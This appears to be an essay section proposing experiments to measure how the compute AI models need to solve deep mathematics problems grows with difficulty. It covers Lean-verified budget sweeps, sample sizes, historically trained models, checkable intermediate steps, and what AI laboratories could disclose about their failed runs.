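Lean can check a finished proof within minutes, so mathematics is the most practical field for measuring how much compute deep problems need. The simplest experiment keeps the model fixed and increases the compute per problem, because the four cost curves predict different results.

### What each curve predicts

A hypothetical list has 60 open problems that would each take experts between 100 and 100,000 hours, with 20 problems in each tenfold range. At the starting budget, the model solves the 20 problems that take up to 1,000 hours. The power law below has an exponent of 2, the exponential curve has a half-life of 100 hours, and the ceiling is at 1,000 hours.

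| Cost curve | Solved at 10 times the budget | Solved at 100 times the budget | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 40 | 60 | Longer problems cost more per expert hour |
| Power law | 30 | 40 | The second tenfold increase extends the model's reach by a clearly smaller factor than the first |
| Exponential | 22 | 24 | The second increase extends its reach by as large a factor as the first |
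| Ceiling | 20 | 20 | The model repeatedly solves problems beyond the supposed ceiling |

On the exponential curve, ten times the compute extends the model's reach from 1,000 hours to only about 1,300, and a hundred times the compute extends it to about 1,600. A power law with an exponent of 9 would give almost the same counts, so this experiment could rule out slow growth in the compute required but could not distinguish a very steep power law from an exponential.

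The counts also depend on how many problems the list has in each tenfold range of expert hours. With 40 per range instead of 20, the power law would add 20 problems at ten times the budget, as many as the proportional curve adds in the table. Researchers therefore need to know roughly how many expert hours each problem would take.

Repeated failures can't prove that a ceiling exists, no matter how many there are, because the chance of success may just be very small. Some problems may also have no solution of the kind the test accepts. Adamczewski and Bloom note that this may apply to 10–40% of the problems in Epoch AI's earlier benchmark of open problems, which asks for objects that a program can check. A model would then seem to reach a ceiling when it had only run out of solvable problems. Accepting either a proof or a disproof in Lean avoids most of this difficulty.

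### How many problems are needed?

FrontierMath Erdős has 68 problems, of which two (3%) were solved in the official run and five (7%) across all attempts. Suppose these results came from two different budgets, with three problems solved at only one of them. Even if the budget made no difference, all three would be solved at the same budget a quarter of the time, so 68 problems are far too few to detect a difference of this size.

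Telling a 3% solve rate from a 7% one takes about 930 problems if each budget gets its own list of 465. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both budgets are tested on the same problems, and the larger one solves everything the smaller one does, about 200 problems are enough. If 1% of the problems are solved only at the smaller budget, by chance, the number rises to about 290.

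These figures treat the problems as independent. Seven of the 68 Erdős conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom say a single insight might conceivably settle all seven, so a list with many such groups needs more problems.

Finding 300 deep problems in one field is hard. OEIS Open, a benchmark based on an encyclopedia of number sequences, has 492 conjectures, but their mathematical significance is uncertain. The 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important might be a better source. OpenAI claimed proofs for 90 of them in its October release, which leaves about 410, minus any that others have solved since.

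### A budget sweep with every failure published

For a budget sweep, researchers would register 300 problems and their Lean statements before any attempt. One model would then try every problem with budgets of $300, $3,000 and $30,000, without internet access or human help. If every attempt used its full budget, the sweep would cost about $10 million, less than NPR's estimate for OpenAI's September effort on the Millennium problems. Using the $30,000 budget on only a random third of the problems would cut the cost to about $4 million.

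The sweep should also compare one $3,000 attempt with ten fresh $300 attempts at the same problem, to show whether a gain comes from longer work or from more tries. Researchers should also record how much the attempts differ, because ten attempts that all follow one argument explore much less than ten different ones. When Adamczewski and Bloom compared Astra's repeated solutions, they found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem #74, while the two disproofs of problem #1 were essentially the same.

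The biggest threat to this design is a change of model during the test. If a company improves its model between the low-compute and high-compute runs, the effect of better training will look like a gain from using more inference compute. The company should therefore provide a frozen version, and the researchers should test the three compute budgets in random order. They could also repeat 20 control problems at the beginning and end to detect any change.

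Solutions may become public while the test is running, but a model can't use them if it has no internet access and its training ended earlier. Later models may have seen the solutions in training, so the FrontierMath Erdős protocol allows researchers to drop every conjecture solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. By late October, 17 of the 68 had been solved. The remaining 51 are probably harder on average, so a new model's score on them isn't comparable with an older model's score on all 68.

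### Expert hours estimated in advance

A second study would measure how the compute needed to solve a problem grows with the expert hours it requires. Before any model tries a problem, four specialists would independently estimate how many hours the best-suited person would need for a 50% chance of solving it. Researchers would sort the problems into five bands by estimated hours, draw 60 at random from each, and test models on them at a range of compute budgets.

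On a chart with both axes logarithmic, the proportional curve is a straight line with a slope of 1, and a power law is a steeper straight line. The exponential bends upwards, and a ceiling appears as a vertical line. Problems the model doesn't solve have to stay in the analysis, recorded as needing more compute than the budget, because leaving them out would make the longest problems appear to need much less compute than they do.

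Errors in the experts' estimates would also flatten the line. Suppose the true hours typically vary by a factor of ten between problems, and a single expert's estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten. The measured slope would then be half the true one, so a power law with an exponent of 2 would appear to have an exponent of 1. Averaging four experts with independent errors would raise the measured slope to 1.6. Averaging would help less if the experts shared misconceptions, which seems likely for problems that nobody knows how to solve.

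Researchers can estimate the size of these errors by adding First Proof problems and comparing other experts' time estimates with the hours the problems' authors spent solving them, if the authors kept records. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of these problems had been open for years before their authors solved them.

The choice of problems can also bias the curve, because people tend to nominate long problems that look suitable for AI. Drawing problems at random within each band limits this bias, as long as the researchers do not replace any after seeing the results.

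### Models trained only on old texts

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can produce a new scientific theory. In the February 2026 version, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In an earlier interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he asked whether a system could have invented the game of Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

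The model has to be trained from scratch, because instructing a modern one to forget later periods doesn't remove what it learned about them. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that showing a modern model examples of old prose did not make it write in a period style. Further training on old texts produced a style that passed an automated test, but people could still tell it from authentic text.

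Several suitable models already exist:

| Model | Latest text in training | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | Before 1905 | 3.29 billion | About 40 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54-billion-token corpus |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | – |

According to the *GPT-1905* model card, the model's knowledge includes Max Planck's early work but not special relativity or the photon. *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026) describes measures taken to keep later text out of both TypewriterLM's corpus and its instruction tuning.

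These models are far too small for a failure to be strong evidence. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), talkie's developers hope to collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as GPT-3.5. That would be about a hundredth of the 100 trillion tokens Nesov assumed modern developers might have. A success would be impressive, but a model at that level could fail to derive general relativity because it is bad at mathematics.

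A more informative test would use about 100 later discoveries instead of one, ranging from small results published a year after the cutoff to major theories published decades later. The model would first have to pass an exam on the science of its own period. Researchers would then run it with more and more inference compute. If the model kept making the small discoveries as compute increased but never reached the major ones, that would suggest a ceiling for this model. Steady progress through the list would favour one of the other curves.

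Leaked text is the most serious problem. A reprinted book may have a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. *Introducing talkie* describes a measurement that could help detect leaks. The developers calculated how surprising each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events was to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, particularly those in the 1950s. If it had not risen, they would have had reason to suspect a leak. But an average over thousands of events could easily miss one leaked physics article, so researchers should also search the corpus for later terms and equations.

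Even correctly dated texts can contain part of the answer. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent local effects, so a model trained on texts up to 1911 could start from one of the central ideas of general relativity. A model trained only on English texts, as TypewriterLM was, would miss much of the physics of the time because it was published in German. The cutoff date and the training languages therefore affect how much of the discovery is left for the model to make.

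The prompt can give away the answer as well. Asking whether gravity might be a property of space and time would supply the idea being tested for. Someone who has seen only the period documents should write the questions, and some of them should be about theories that turned out to be wrong.

Researchers could run a cheaper version with present-day models. Astra failed in all of Epoch AI's attempts at 12 of the 17 Erdős conjectures that have since been solved. According to the FrontierMath Erdős page, as of 29 October no model in the benchmark had a published training cutoff later than June, which was before any of the solutions appeared. Researchers could give Astra larger budgets on those 12 problems, since each has a solution it cannot have seen. If it still solved none, they could rule out impossibility as the explanation. Twelve problems are too few to fit a curve, but the list will grow.

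### Problems with and without intermediate checks

If most of the cost comes from early errors that nobody notices, checking intermediate steps should make long problems much cheaper. Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of problems from the same field with similar estimated hours, where Lean can check the steps of only one problem in each pair. The table shows the predicted cost for a model that succeeds half of the time at 100 hours, assuming each hour of work costs $1.

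| Expert hours | Checked every 100 hours | Unchecked, constant hazard | Unchecked, falling hazard (log-logistic, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $400 | $800 | $600 |
| 400 | $800 | $6,400 | $2,000 |
| 800 | $1,600 | $204,800 | $7,200 |

The predictions for a constant hazard and a falling one are close at 200 hours. At 800 hours, unchecked work takes 128 times as much compute as checked work under a constant hazard and 4.5 times as much under a falling one, so pairs of long problems are much more informative than pairs of short ones. If checking made little difference even at 800 hours, the model would probably be failing because it lacked an idea or a workable plan.

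A person who divides a problem into checkable steps also gives the model a plan, perhaps without meaning to, and the plan may help more than the checks. The model should therefore write its own intermediate steps for both problems in a pair, or receive equally detailed plans for both.

Matched problems may still differ, since Lean's library covers some fields better than others. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model the same problem in two runs that share no memory. In one run, the model could submit any intermediate result to Lean, while in the other it would receive only a pass or fail on its final proof. This isolates the value of checking intermediate results, but only for problems that can be stated in Lean.

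For the rest, people have to grade the answers. In First Proof's second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and each submission had two or three referees. At that rate, 100 submissions would need 200 to 300 reviews. Adamczewski and Bloom note that referees, unlike Lean, can judge a proof's novelty and clarity, but that they have to repeat the work for every new system.

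### Benchmarks that have not moved from zero

In an online discussion around the time of OpenAI's o3, participants disagreed about whether models had made any progress at generating deep insights or taking a broad context into account. One of them proposed "anti-saturated" benchmarks, on which scores had not yet noticeably risen above zero. Such benchmarks would turn a vague impression that models are not improving at something into a claim that could be proved wrong.

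Four of the five models tested on FrontierMath Erdős scored zero. But a model that solves none of the 68 problems could still have a true solve rate of up to about 4%, so a zero can't show whether it has no ability or a little. Researchers could learn more by giving partial credit, for example for proving an important special case, as long as they decide what counts before the test.

Choosing problems because a model failed at them can also create a false appearance of progress. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems. After one attempt at each, researchers discard the roughly 30 it solved and call the other 970 an anti-saturated benchmark. On its next attempt, the same model would solve about 29 of them, so its score would rise from zero to about 3% even though the model had not improved. Running the same model several times before finalizing the list would prevent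 this.

### What the laboratories could publish

OpenAI may already have much of the data for a cost curve. Its model tried about 4,000 problems in October, and OpenAI published no result for roughly 3,600 of them. With about 4,000 problems, the margin of error on the 9.3% solve rate would be about one percentage point.

Some of the 3,600 may not be failures. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. The 372 solved "problems" are also families of related results, which can include consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI would need to label each of the 4,000 as solved, partly solved, solved but unpublished, or failed.

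Mathematicians have already asked for some of this information. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the independent panel advising OpenAI had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind their results. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on the panel's recommendations. It published the average compute per result, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that it did not give figures for specific problems.

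Those figures would show when the solutions arrived. If each doubling of compute was still producing as many new solutions when the runs stopped, a larger budget would probably have solved more. If nearly all the solutions came early and the failed runs continued much longer, the model had probably reached a plateau. The average of three hours fits either case. Zvi thinks OpenAI could have tried much harder, which would make the first case more likely, but only the individual figures can show which case is correct.

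Publishing the failures would also give researchers a list of problems for the next experiment. Experts could estimate how many hours each of 300 randomly chosen failed problems would take, and OpenAI could then rerun its model on them with ten times the compute. At Leech and colleagues' estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result, the rerun would cost between $300,000 and $3 million. OpenAI could keep the amount of compute private by reporting each run as a multiple of the median run, which would preserve the shape of the cost curve.

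In February, OpenAI released its model's attempts at all ten First Proof problems. The October list is much longer, and some failures might reveal which problems the company still hopes to solve, but it could publish those failures after a fixed delay.

Successes can be missing from the record too. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium problem, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. The article also reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the proof in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, anyone reporting a cost for Navier–Stokes would have to specify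 which proof it covers.

Even a complete record would leave outsiders relying on OpenAI's account of its own runs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted by Engadget, thinks people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Without releasing the model publicly, OpenAI could let an outside group run the frozen model on a few hundred of the same problems.

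Anthropic could do a similar experiment on the Riemann hypothesis if it has kept both the summer version of Claude, which failed, and the November version. It could give the summer version Alpöge's starting idea from Stepanov's proof and run the November version without it. If the summer version then succeeded, the idea would account for much of the difference. If the November version succeeded without the idea, better training or a larger budget would be the more likely explanation, and running both versions on the same budget would distinguish between these.
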